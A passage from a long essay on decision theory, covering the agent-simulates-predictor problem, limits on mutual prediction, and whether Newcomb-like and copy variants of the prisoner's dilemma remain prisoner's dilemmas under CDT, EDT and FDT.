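In 2011 Slepnev stated a formal version of the problem. His agent examines all proofs up to some great length and takes the act for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor examines only much shorter proofs, but it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent, which is enough for it to derive the agent's choice.

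1. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box contains some amount X.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
3. It will take one box only if it also proves that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000.
4. If it took one box on that basis, it would have proved two different payoffs for an act it really performed, so its proof system would be inconsistent.
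5. The system is consistent, so the agent will take both boxes.

A short proof is enough because the predictor doesn't need to know X. The predictor's forecast is correct, and the agent's greater computing power only lets the agent confirm that the box is empty.

Patrick LaVictoire compared a case where a proof-based agent avoids this result with one where it doesn't. One player uses Peano arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof.

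| Agent's search | Predictor's search | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited length | Peano arithmetic, no limit | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, limited length | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |

Without running the predictor, the successful agent can prove that the predictor will forecast its act correctly, so it proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It can't prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, because if it did, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would have forecast this and left the opaque box empty. The unsuccessful agent can work out what the predictor does but can't prove in general that the predictor's axioms are reliable. If the opaque box is full, it proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and finds nothing better. The predictor can prove that this agent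 takes both boxes in either case.

These cases change the players' axioms as well as their computing power, so they don't show that computing power alone causes the failure. One could respond that the unsuccessful agent is right to take both boxes, because it doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the agent's axioms also imply that one-boxing would pay nothing, although the predictor would have filled the box if it had proved that the agent would take only one. FDT's impossible suppositions raise the same difficulty. Once the agent can prove what the predictor did, it has no obvious way to suppose that the predictor did something else.

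Another response is that the agent makes its real choice before running the predictor. If the run reveals what the agent is bound to do, we can ask what it should have decided beforehand, which is an ordinary Newcomb problem. At that earlier point, the agent could adopt a policy of taking one box whatever it learns. This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because it doesn't settle how much the agent should think before adopting a policy. The agent may choose badly if it thinks too little, but if it thinks too much, it will already have worked out the forecast.

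People also disagree about whether the problem is fair, and one of the posts listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page has that question as its title. In Filan's example of a clearly unfair problem, someone punches you if you follow a particular decision theory and gives you a million dollars if you don't. A common minimum requirement for fairness is that the payoff depends on what you do, not on which theory you follow. Drescher's predictor seems to meet this requirement, since it rewards any agent it can tell will take one box. But an agent that took one box for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow might find the box empty, so the payoff also depends on how easy the agent is to predict.

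### Which player moves first

The "agent simulates predictor" problem fits a rule that Dai had proposed in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under this rule, if only one player can simulate the other, the player who can be simulated moves first in the logical order. Here the agent simulates the predictor, so the agent moves second and takes the prediction as given. Dai proposed the rule because the physical order of moves doesn't determine the logical order when players reason about each other's reasoning. He counted any reliable shortcut as simulation, as long as the player had trustworthy information about the other's code.

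Yudkowsky objected that the rule rewards weakness. In his example, even a perfect predictor is at a disadvantage in Chicken, because it foresees when its opponent is set on driving straight and must then swerve or crash. But he thought a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, since it can always use less. He also argued that if both players want to move first, neither is likely to succeed, and that no fixed logical order could settle such cases.

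The reply in the thread was that using less computing power may not help, because opponents who reason the same way may also use less, and an opponent that can't simulate you may not trust you. But a player who really lacks the power still seems to have the advantage if the opponent knows it. Participants in the same exchange called this the problem of "stupid winners" and wondered whether complaining about it was like a two-boxer complaining that one-boxers keep getting rich.

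Yudkowsky didn't accept that his theory led to this outcome. He argued that an agent can choose which commitments to respond to. Giving in to threats gives others a reason to make them, just as accepting mutually beneficial offers encourages more offers. He also said that "I simulate you simulating me" ends quickly in simple cases, because at the inner level the agent supposes an output for itself instead of running itself again. Drescher's problem supports Dai's side, at least for agents that treat whatever they can prove as fixed.

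Moving second is an advantage in war and in rock-paper-scissors. Another commenter added haggling, where a buyer and seller who are both unsure of the fair price each want the other to name a price first. Yudkowsky suggested that in rock-paper-scissors the better predictor really moves first, by committing to the policy of beating whatever the other side plays. The reply was that an opponent with more computing power could make this policy useless by choosing its move with a calculation too long for the predictor to finish, such as one using an enormous number of digits of pi.

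The thread then describes a hypothetical tournament in which programs can read each other's code and each has exactly 100 million steps. One proposed solution was a program that starts from an arbitrary number, scrambles it repeatedly until time has almost run out, and turns the result into a move. The opponent can read this program but doesn't have time to run it and then respond. So when both programs have equal computing power, a move can stay secret even if the code is public, provided that nobody finds a faster way to compute the result.

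### What two predictors can't both do

David Wolpert's work on inference shows that every prediction algorithm fails on at least one task, a result that Wolpert and Benford mention. More computing power can't remove this limit. For example, a device that must answer "yes" or "no" will be wrong if it is asked whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it has predicted a "no" that it didn't give, and if it answers "no", it has denied giving the answer it just gave.

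In 2008 Wolpert extended this to pairs of devices. Suppose we ask device A whether device B will answer "yes", and ask B whether A will answer "no". If A answers "yes", it is right only if B also answers "yes", but then B is wrong about A. If A answers "no", it is right only if B answers "no", and B is wrong again. So if we can put any question to one device whatever we ask the other, they can't both be right about each other in every case. The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on how fast either device is.

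The result still allows the devices to predict each other fairly accurately. Suppose we toss a separate coin for each device to decide whether to ask it "Will the other device answer 'yes'?" or "Will the other device answer 'no'?" Both devices can be right when the coins agree, and exactly one is right when they differ. Their average accuracy can therefore be as high as 75%, which is above the 60% at which an EDT agent cooperates in the running dilemma. One device could be right every time if the other were right only half the time.

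The result also doesn't rule out FairBot's success against itself, since each FairBot looks for a proof that the other cooperates, and both can find one. The contradiction appears in games where one player wants to match the other's move and the other wants to avoid a match, so two perfect predictors couldn't both act on correct forecasts. Two predictors that match each other's moves in a prisoner's dilemma have the opposite problem, because both can be right whether they both cooperate or both defect. Something else, such as Löb's theorem or a small chance of cooperating without predicting the other's move, has to determine which outcome occurs.

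## Whether the game is still a prisoner's dilemma

RickJS thought that Dai's programs had broken a rule of the prisoner's dilemma. Whether they did depends on which features a game must have to count as one, and writers on the subject don't agree on a list.

### What the name may require

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make their ideas easier to follow. The prisoners' separate rooms are part of that story, so we could drop them without changing the payoffs.

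We can list five things that the name might require:

1. Both players' payoffs are in the order T > R > P > S.
2. Defection dominates cooperation for both players.
3. The players choose independently, so neither choice responds to the other or is evidence about it.
4. Each player's move is secret until the other has chosen.
5. Both players have something at stake.

In the table, "in part" means that a player may know the other's move without having seen it.

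| Game | Payoff order | Dominance | Independence | Secrecy | Two stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Only for you | Only for you | No | In part | No |
| Dilemma between exact copies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dilemma against a selfish predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Dilemma against a matching predictor | Only for you | Only for you | No | In part | Depends on the story |
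| Dilemma with shared source code | Yes | For moves, not for programs | For programmers, not for programs | In part | Yes |
| Dilemma played in turn | Yes | Only for the second player | No | No | Yes |

The payoffs have to include everything a player cares about. In his long comment of 28 August, RickJS imagined a prisoner who gives the other's payoff 0.3 times the weight of his own. If the other prisoner cooperates, cooperating is worth 6.5 to him and defecting 6. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.3. Cooperation dominates, as it does at any weight above 0.2, so this prisoner isn't in a prisoner's dilemma even though the police are offering the same deal.

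Newcomb's predictor fits the list worst. As far as Woodward (2006) could tell in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, it wants the agent to leave with something but not everything, and doesn't care whether that is a thousand dollars or a million. If we suppose instead that it only wants to be right, and give it 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, then mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good for it, and neither of its moves dominates the other.

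A matching predictor can have a stake in the running dilemma if it gets the usual payoff of 6, 5, 1 or 0, plus a bonus b whenever its move matches yours. Against a cooperator, it gets 5 + b by matching and 6 by defecting, so matching is better for it only if b is above 1. But mutual cooperation is then its best outcome, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

When programs read each other's code, the programmers choose which program to submit. A program that always defects gets 1 against CliqueBot, while another CliqueBot gets 5, so always defecting is no longer the dominant choice of program, although defecting is still the dominant move. Taking turns has a similar effect on the first player, who does better by cooperating if the second player will copy the first move.

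### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Lewis argued that the differences between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are superficial. Woodward sets out the argument before criticising it. Lewis describes a prisoner's situation by three facts:

1. I can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. I may also get a million dollars, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you don't take your thousand.

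With the running payoffs, the thousand in Newcomb's problem corresponds to the 1 you gain by defecting, and the million corresponds to the 5 you gain when the other player cooperates.

Someone facing Newcomb's problem can say the same, except that the million depends on a forecast that I won't take my thousand. Lewis turns this forecast into the other prisoner's choice in four steps:

1. The predictor may make its forecast before, during or after my choice, as long as I don't learn the forecast first.
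2. Nobody has to make a forecast at all. It is enough that some process takes place whose outcome could justify one, and that the million depends on that outcome.
3. The process could be a replica of me, facing a replica of my problem. I then get the million if and only if my replica leaves his thousand.
4. The replica can be a poor one, because the two views of rational choice already conflict when the process does only a little better than chance. Another person in my situation is a rough replica of me, and that person can be you.

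The last step establishes the third fact about the prisoner, and Lewis concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side", one for each prisoner. He thought this answered people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too strange to learn from, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

His three facts describe only dilemmas in which defecting gains the same amount whatever the other player does, as in the running example, but extending them to other dilemmas would be easy. More importantly, he compares the two problems only from one player's position. The other prisoner also faces a Newcomb problem, but the predictor doesn't, so his argument can't show that the two games are the same for everyone in them.

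### Objections to Lewis

Sobel's *Not Every Prisoner's Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1985) attacked the last step. Lewis's equivalence needs a prisoner who sees her own choice as evidence about her partner's, and the payoffs don't require her to see it that way. Neal describes a case where she shouldn't. Suppose Alice knows that each person in her population independently cooperates with a probability of, say, 60%. If she cooperates, she should still put the chance that her partner cooperates at 60%. EDT then agrees with CDT in recommending defection.

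Lewis's defenders can accept all this. Newcomb's problem loses its interest in the same way when the predictor does no better than chance, so each prisoner's dilemma still has a matching Newcomb problem. In that problem, the predictor foresees the player's choice as reliably as one prisoner's choice indicates the other's.

Neal doubts that people would treat the matched problems alike. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts 20% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. The average, 0.55, is above Lewis's threshold of 0.5005, so an EDT agent takes one box, which raises the chance of getting the million from 10% to 20%. But the agent gives up a visible thousand for an opaque box that is probably empty. Neal suspects that supporters of EDT would be more willing to cooperate in the matching dilemma than to take one box here.

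Another worry is that a prisoner may already have the evidence that her choice would give her. In the smoking lesion problem, defenders of EDT say that the lesion produces an urge to smoke, or "tickle", which the smoker can notice. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no more evidence about the lesion. Alice might likewise notice that she is inclined to take the money, and treat that as the evidence about her partner. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that the prisoners may share a way of deliberating as well as an inclination. Alice can't know how her deliberation will end until she has decided, so her decision still gives her new evidence.

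José Luis Bermúdez objects to comparing the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem. As Neal reports his argument, the prisoner's dilemma is a problem of strategic choice, in which a player by definition has no knowledge of the other's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the forecast depends probabilistically on the act. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology that leaves open what the prisoners should do. Bermúdez's objection also seems to confuse knowledge with evidence. A poker player who can't see her opponent's hand doesn't know what is in it, but if she holds two aces, she has good evidence that her opponent doesn't hold the other two.

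Woodward objects that real dilemmas are rarely played once. Trade negotiations, price competition and the use of common pasture bring the same parties together repeatedly. In a repeated Newcomb problem with a predictor slightly better than chance, he argues, the agent would do better to leave the thousand every time. He concludes that the case for two-boxing in a single Newcomb problem doesn't carry over to everyday dilemmas. He is right, and Lewis's remark about how common the dilemmas are makes that mistake easy to make. But future rounds give even a CDT agent a reason to cooperate now, because cooperation can cause others to cooperate later. The equivalence Lewis claimed is between the one-shot problems, so Woodward's examples don't affect it.

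### Players who are bound to choose alike

The game theorist Ken Binmore, who discusses arguments for cooperation between identical players in *Playing Fair* (1994) and later work, thinks they analyse the wrong game. If two players are bound to make the same move, neither can exploit the other, so the outcomes that pay 6 and 0 are impossible and only 5 each or 1 each remain. Anyone would choose 5, but that choice isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because there is no longer a temptation to defect against a cooperator.

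If we keep the unequal outcomes, Binmore argues, the players' similarity doesn't support cooperating. Two rational players in a symmetrical dilemma will make the same move, because each sees that defection dominates and so defects. It doesn't follow that if one cooperated, the other would too.

Douglas Hofstadter had argued the opposite in 1983. He held that if reason dictates an answer, all rational players will reach it, and that they can take this into account while reasoning. They know that they will all cooperate or all defect, so they cooperate. He called this superrationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) stresses that nothing supernatural links the players, who apply the same logic to the same assumptions. Ordinary people don't reliably reason this way. When Hofstadter put a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends, fourteen defected.

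Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), defends cooperation with a replica without changing the payoffs. He imagines a symmetrical universe in which he has a double who does whatever he does, so if he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. He admits that he doesn't cause the second throw, but says he can ensure it by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as causing for anyone who wants the second bird dead.

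In Leslie's version of the dilemma, a prisoner sits opposite a computer model of himself that copies his every gesture. Each has one button for confessing and another for not confessing. If neither confesses, the prisoner gets a million minutes of freedom, and if both confess, he gets a thousand. Confessing gains him a thousand minutes whatever the model does. Leslie thinks a prisoner who has watched the model follow his hands for hours would be foolish to confess for that reason.

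Leslie then replaces the computer with an actor who tries to imitate the prisoner and occasionally fails. The four payoffs stay the same, so confessing still gains a thousand minutes in either column. But nobody would confess for that reason, since the actor would almost certainly confess too. He concludes that the dominance argument is wrong to treat the two choices as unconnected, whether their connection is causal or quasi-causal.

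The comparison is weaker than it looks because the actor watches the prisoner and responds to what he does. The actor's case is therefore a dilemma played in turn, and Binmore could say it shows why the payoffs alone don't define a game. A CDT agent would also refuse to confess in front of the actor but would confess in front of the model. The example persuades only those who already think quasi-causing should count in a decision.

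Leslie's better answer to Binmore is the case of imperfect replicas. Suppose random changes in the computer's power supply mean that it matches the prisoner only 92% of the time. The two can now choose differently, so the unequal outcomes stay in the payoff table and the game is a prisoner's dilemma even by Binmore's standard. With the same payoffs as before, an EDT agent still expects 4.6 from cooperating and only 1.4 from defecting. Replicas can therefore matter even when they aren't certain to match.

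Striking out impossible outcomes also raises a difficulty in the perfect case. Suppose the players are two copies of a program that never randomises, and the program cooperates. Then neither unilateral nor mutual defection is possible. If we removed every outcome that the program rules out, only mutual cooperation would remain, and there would be nothing to choose. Binmore's two outcomes remain only if we suppose that the program might have been different and change both copies together. A CDT agent supposes a change in one copy at a time, which brings back all four outcomes. The question of which game the copies are playing therefore becomes the older dispute about what to hold fixed when we imagine a different choice.

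FDT's defenders treat both copies' choices as changing together and still call the game a prisoner's dilemma. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* gives the usual reasoning that twins implement the same decision algorithm, so an agent's choice settles what both of them do. Joe Carlsmith had compared this kind of control to writing on a whiteboard light-years away. A set of replies to him, *notes on can you control the past*, attributes the apparent magic to a faulty framing. However, the post about realistic twins argues that FDT agents would defect in the case it describes. So even if we accept FDT, identical programs are a poor guide to how merely similar players would act.

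Standard definitions support FDT's defenders in calling the game a prisoner's dilemma. Fourny defines a game of this kind by its players, their available strategies, and the payoffs for every combination of strategies. This definition doesn't require the players' choices to be independent. That assumption comes in with the Nash equilibrium, which tests each player's move while holding the others' moves fixed.

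### Fourny's equilibrium for predictable players

Fourny openly drops this assumption. He assumes instead that, in every possible world, the players are rational and correctly predict each other, so if one had chosen differently, the other would have anticipated it. He, Reiche and Dupuy had developed a solution for players who move in turn, and this extends it to players who move simultaneously. With simultaneous moves, he writes, the prediction happens "in another room" instead of in the past.

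He finds the solution, which he calls the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, by elimination. In each round, he works out the highest payoff each player can guarantee, counting only the outcomes that are left, and discards every outcome that gives any player less than their guaranteed payoff.

In the running dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so we discard the two outcomes in which someone gets 0, leaving mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If these are the only possible outcomes, cooperating guarantees 5, so we discard mutual defection too, and only mutual cooperation remains.

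Hofstadter's rule gives the same answer here, but it applies only to symmetrical games, where we can assume that both players make the same move. Fourny's rule also covers asymmetrical games, such as the following one from his paper. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

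The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing right. Three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6), with the row player's payoff first. With only these three left, the row player can guarantee 6 by choosing top, and the column player can guarantee 8 by choosing left. Only the top-left outcome, (6, 8), meets both of these new guarantees.

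The Nash equilibrium is bottom and right, with payoffs of 5 and 6, so both players do better under Fourny's solution. But if the column player still played left, the row player could switch to bottom and get 7. The row player faces the same temptation as a prisoner whose partner will cooperate, and resists it only because the column player would have foreseen the switch.

Fourny proves that there is never more than one such equilibrium and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. The proofs cover games where players don't randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Some games, such as Chicken, have no such equilibrium. Suppose each driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. We first discard the crash. Going straight then guarantees 3, because the only outcome it can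 still lead to is the one where the other driver swerves. But no outcome gives both drivers 3, so we discard all the remaining outcomes.

The assumptions are very strong. Fourny says that players don't have to predict each other perfectly, as long as they believe that they do and would in every possible world. That is enough to make two believers cooperate, but a believer who meets an ordinary selfish player will cooperate and get 0. He also suggests that players stuck with a bad equilibrium could sign a contract to act as though they held the belief, which wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to predict. But the contract would be binding, and the prisoner's dilemma usually rules out binding agreements.

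### Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal agrees with Lewis that CDT and EDT conflict over the prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks a different version of Newcomb's problem is the right comparison. In what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, one forecast covers everyone. Let q be the fraction of a population who take only the opaque box. You know that q is one of two values, such as 80% or 20%, but not which. The opaque box contains the million if q is above 50%.

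Your choice is evidence about q. If you start out thinking the two values are equally likely and then take one box, you should raise the probability of the higher value to 80%. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But the box has the same contents for everyone in the population, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and one-boxers can't argue here that they end up richer.

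Neal's prisoners are two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who are about to flee to separate countries. Company rules prevented them from paying themselves, so each has authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the morning of the payments, a new rule lets each cancel the other's $1 million and pay herself $1,000 instead. They can't communicate, and neither cares what happens to the other or expects to meet her again.

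Alice knows little about Sue except that they come from the same population of embezzlers. If Alice leaves the payment alone, this suggests that embezzlers tend to do so, and therefore that Sue will too. But it is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of the same type, such as Mary. A Newcomb predictor examines Alice in particular, whereas Sue's choice "predicts" Alice's only in the way it would predict Mary's. Neal therefore compares the dilemma to the impersonal problem.

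How much Alice's choice tells her about Sue's depends on how much she already knows about people like them. Suppose her knowledge is equivalent to having seen 2a embezzlers make this choice, half of whom cooperated. Before deciding, she thinks Sue is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If Alice cooperates, the probability that Sue cooperates rises to

(a + 1)/(2a + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2).

If Alice defects, the probability falls by the same amount. With a million and a thousand dollars at stake, EDT recommends cooperation as long as she has seen the equivalent of fewer than 1,000 cases. With the payoffs in the running example, EDT recommends cooperation only if the probability rises above 0.6, which requires a to be below 2. An EDT agent who had seen two cooperators and two defectors would be indifferent, and one who had seen more of each would defect. In an ordinary dilemma between strangers,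 then, even a little experience of how people behave removes most of EDT's reason to cooperate.

Neal thinks Alice should cancel the payment no matter how little she knows. If we paired all the embezzlers in a population at random, those who cooperated would end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defected. Cooperators can do better only if the population is divided into groups with different rates of cooperation and people are paired within their own group. We can see this with the running payoffs and two groups of equal size.

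| | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Group where 90% cooperate | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Group where 10% cooperate | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both groups together | 4.1 | 1.9 |

Defectors do better by 1 in each group, but cooperators do much better overall because most of them belong to the group where cooperation is common. EDT's advice is based on the bottom row, since on that theory a player who doesn't know her group should treat her choice as evidence about which group she is in. Neal's advice is based on the rows above, because defecting doesn't move anyone into a different group. He thinks any remaining discomfort about defecting is moral and comes from our reluctance to accept that the players care only about money.

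He supports this with an example about voting, which Ahmed had treated as a dilemma with many players. A selfish voter is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. Her tolerance has had more effect, so she supports the liberal candidate. She thinks her decision whether to vote indicates what other conscientious people will do, but most of them are conservatives. By EDT's reasoning, she should stay at home, because her voting would be evidence that more conservatives will vote. She might have a selfish reason not to bother, since one vote is so unlikely to matter, but it is hard to believe that the evidence about other voters is the right reason.

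Neal makes a strong case about strangers, but the analogy doesn't extend to copies. A perfect replica of Alice would choose as Alice does but might be no help in predicting Mary's choice, so the match is as specific to Alice as any predictor's forecast of her choice would be. CDT still recommends defecting against the replica because neither player affects the other. But Neal can't support that verdict by pointing out that defectors do better within each group, because if each pair of copies is its own group, no group contains both a cooperator and a defector.

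### Games in which everyone wants the same thing

In 2026, seventeen years after Dai posted his game with three programs, a commenter returned to the thread with an explanation of why the game had been so hard to settle. Researchers had since produced several formal versions of Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT. According to the comment, these versions were all meant to solve games of pure coordination, in which every player assigns the same value to each outcome and the only difficulty is getting them to act together.

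Newcomb's problem belongs to this class if we count the predictor's model of you as a second player, since both of you want the real you to leave with the million. So does the problem of the absent-minded driver, who needs to turn off at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He wants the same thing at both exits. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't belong, because if only one player cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 6. In Dai's game, one of Omega's programs wanted paperclips and the other wanted staples, so they didn't share a goal even though they reasoned alike.

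Exact copies are an easy case for these theories because, if we assume that both make the same move, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible. Both copies prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each copy 5 instead of 1. Their interests conflict only over the unequal outcomes, which Binmore said this assumption removes. He and the defenders of FDT can therefore agree on what the copies would achieve by reasoning as one player but disagree about whether this solves the prisoner's dilemma.

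When the players are only roughly alike, their interests conflict again. For example, in one of Tennenholtz's unfair program equilibria, the player who does worse would prefer equal cooperation, while the other would prefer to keep the arrangement. A theory that assumes a shared goal doesn't determine which of the two outcomes to pick.

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* had made a similar point earlier. In the discussion of that post, its author described it as an attempt to separate the problems that decision theory can handle from those it can't. The author expected game theory to produce "a zoo of solutions" with no single best one. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, the unsolved problem is how two UDT agents could come to predict and trust each other. Adding cooperation between agents to the theory may therefore take more than a better definition of running the same algorithm.

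### Which conclusions carry over

Whether to call these games prisoner's dilemmas is a question about words, and the answer doesn't determine how anyone should play. Any clear definition will do. A definition that requires only the payoffs covers games with copies, selfish predictors, shared source code or sequential moves. One that also requires independent choices covers games with selfish predictors but not games with copies.

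Whether a variant is still a prisoner's dilemma depends on which conclusions about the ordinary dilemma hold in it. In every variant, you get more by defecting if the other player's move stays the same. The table shows whether two other conclusions hold: that a selfish player should defect, and that both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. It assumes that you are certain you aren't a simulation.

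| Game | CDT | EDT | FDT | Worse for both if both defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box if accuracy is above 0.5005 | One-box if the predictor models you | Only for you |
| Exact copies | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes |
| Selfish predictor | Defect | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Matching predictor | Defect | Cooperate if accuracy is above 0.6 | Cooperate if the predictor models you | Depends on what the predictor wants |
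| Shared code, against CliqueBot | Submit CliqueBot | Submit CliqueBot | Submit CliqueBot | Yes |
| In turn, before a player who copies | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes |

The three theories agree about the game with shared code and the game where you play before a copier, because your choice affects the other player's move in both. They also agree about a selfish predictor, whose move doesn't depend on yours in any sense. They disagree only when the two moves are connected but neither causes the other.

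Secrecy doesn't explain the disagreement, because the theories still disagree about what two copies in separate rooms should do when their moves are completely secret from each other.
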